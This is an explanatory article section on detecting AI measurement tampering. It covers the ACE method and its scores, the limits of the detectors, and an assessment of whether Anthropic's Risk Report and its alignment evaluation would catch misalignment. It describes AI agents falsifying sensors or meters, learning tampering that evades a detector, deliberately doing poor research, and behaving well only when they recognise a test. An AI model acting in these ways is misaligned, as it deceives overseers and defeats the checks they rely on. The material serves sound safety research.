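Measurement tampering is a special case of weak-to-strong generalization, the problem of training a capable model under a supervisor who understands less than the model does. In general, such a supervisor can be wrong because of ordinary misunderstandings, which may leave no particular trace in the model. In the tampering case, the supervisor's measurements would be good enough if nobody interfered with them. A tampering detector therefore has to recognise only one source of error, but it can't help with a task that the supervisor would misjudge even without tampering.

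### Where the idea runs into trouble

Measurement tampering is hard to separate from specification gaming and reward tampering. Specification gaming means meeting an objective as written without doing what its designer wanted. Roger and colleagues reserve "measurement tampering" for cases where an AI purposely subverts several measurements that wouldn't all fail by chance. But they concede that the same act can count as specification gaming if the written objective was "the cameras show a diamond", and as reward tampering if it was "the diamond is in the vault".

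The detection methods need tampering to have a distinctive structure. The function that doubles its input passes two tests by coincidence, without interfering with anything. A program that fails some of its tests may simply have a bug, so disagreement between tests isn't evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that the function and text datasets lack this kind of evidence, and they don't know whether their methods failed there because they are weak or because the datasets are unrealistic. They also have no simple test for whether a model has the internal structure the methods rely on.

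A more serious doubt is whether good measurements exist for the tasks that matter most. Roger and colleagues are optimistic about many tasks, including running a power plant. An AI might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or hack the meters, but people could check for both with enough independent measurements. The researchers accept that the approach covers only concrete, quick outcomes, probably those that appear within about a week in most cases. It wouldn't detect an AI that deliberately did poor research if people could recognise good research only once the whole problem was solved.

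Avoidance goals seem harder in this respect than achievement goals. A power plant's output passes through a few known cables, but harm can occur anywhere. The storeroom's owner could cover the floor with sensors and still miss solvent that seeps into the soil through a crack in the wall, even if nobody had tampered with the sensors and their readings all agreed.

Other people's interference can also confuse a tampering detector. Suppose a vandal tries to cover the floor sensors and the robot stops him. If the robot had done this badly, there would have been signs of tampering, just as if it had tried to cover the sensors itself and failed. Roger and colleagues warn that a detector based on such signs can't tell these cases apart. It might penalise the robot for protecting the sensors.

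The 2023 experiments also didn't include an agent trying to evade the detector. If designers lower an agent's reward whenever the detector flags tampering, training may favour tampering that the detector misses. It may also remove the failed tampering attempts that the detector learns from, leaving only real successes and tampering that falsifies every measurement. To replace those failed attempts, Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that designers could train a separate model with a smaller penalty for inconsistent measurements and run it somewhere safe.

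### Detecting tampering without failed attempts

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tested a method that needs no failed attempts. It addresses the problem that made it hard to ask about the diamond directly, which is that two rules can fit the trusted examples equally well. Instead of hoping that a model learns the right rule, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) tries to learn both:

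1. Train two classifiers to give the correct answer on the trusted examples.
2. Find the untrusted examples on which they already disagree most.
3. Train them to disagree more confidently on those examples, while staying correct on the trusted ones.
4. Repeat.

With luck, one classifier tracks the measurements and the other tracks the diamond. Telling them apart usually takes a few examples with known outcomes. This benchmark fixes the roles in advance by assuming that nobody tampers when the diamond is safe. If the classifiers disagree, the one that answers "no" should be tracking the diamond.

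Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on the diamond and stories datasets, using small models similar to the original ones. ACE used none of the measurements from the untrusted examples. On the diamonds, it scored within about 0.01 of probing for evidence of tampering, and on the stories it clearly beat the baselines. They suggest ACE could be useful against an agent skilled enough never to leave a failed attempt behind.

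Probing for evidence of tampering still came first on both datasets, and it did better than in 2023:

| Dataset | Score that Daniels and colleagues cite from 2023 | Their own score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.95 | 0.985 |
| Generated stories | 0.86 | 0.961 |

The method was the same, so the difference in scores isn't clear evidence of progress. Daniels and colleagues suspect it came from random variation in how they trained the measurement predictor, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. If they are right, the quality of the detector depends heavily on details of the underlying model that are unrelated to tampering.

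ACE also has weaknesses. The designer has to guess a minimum share of untrusted examples on which the two rules disagree. In the storeroom, that means guessing how often the robot tampers, which is close to what the owner wants to find out. The classifiers can also meet the disagreement requirement by using an irrelevant feature, such as a story's style.

These studies tested detectors on models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model would probably predict measurements better. That should help a detector, since poor prediction seems to have been the main problem with the function dataset. But a stronger model could also tamper more skilfully, and scores on fixed datasets don't show which effect would be larger.

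### When the test might miss the problem

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the models the report covers. Part of the evidence is the company's own alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass the assessment despite being misaligned, much as a covered sensor can show no problem when there is one.

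METR examined this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the argument without running new tests on the models.

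A reassuring result is stronger evidence of safety when the assessment was more likely to catch a problem. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned and a safe model always passes the assessment. A pass lowers that chance to about 0.5% if the assessment catches 90% of dangerous models, but only to about 4% if it catches 20%.
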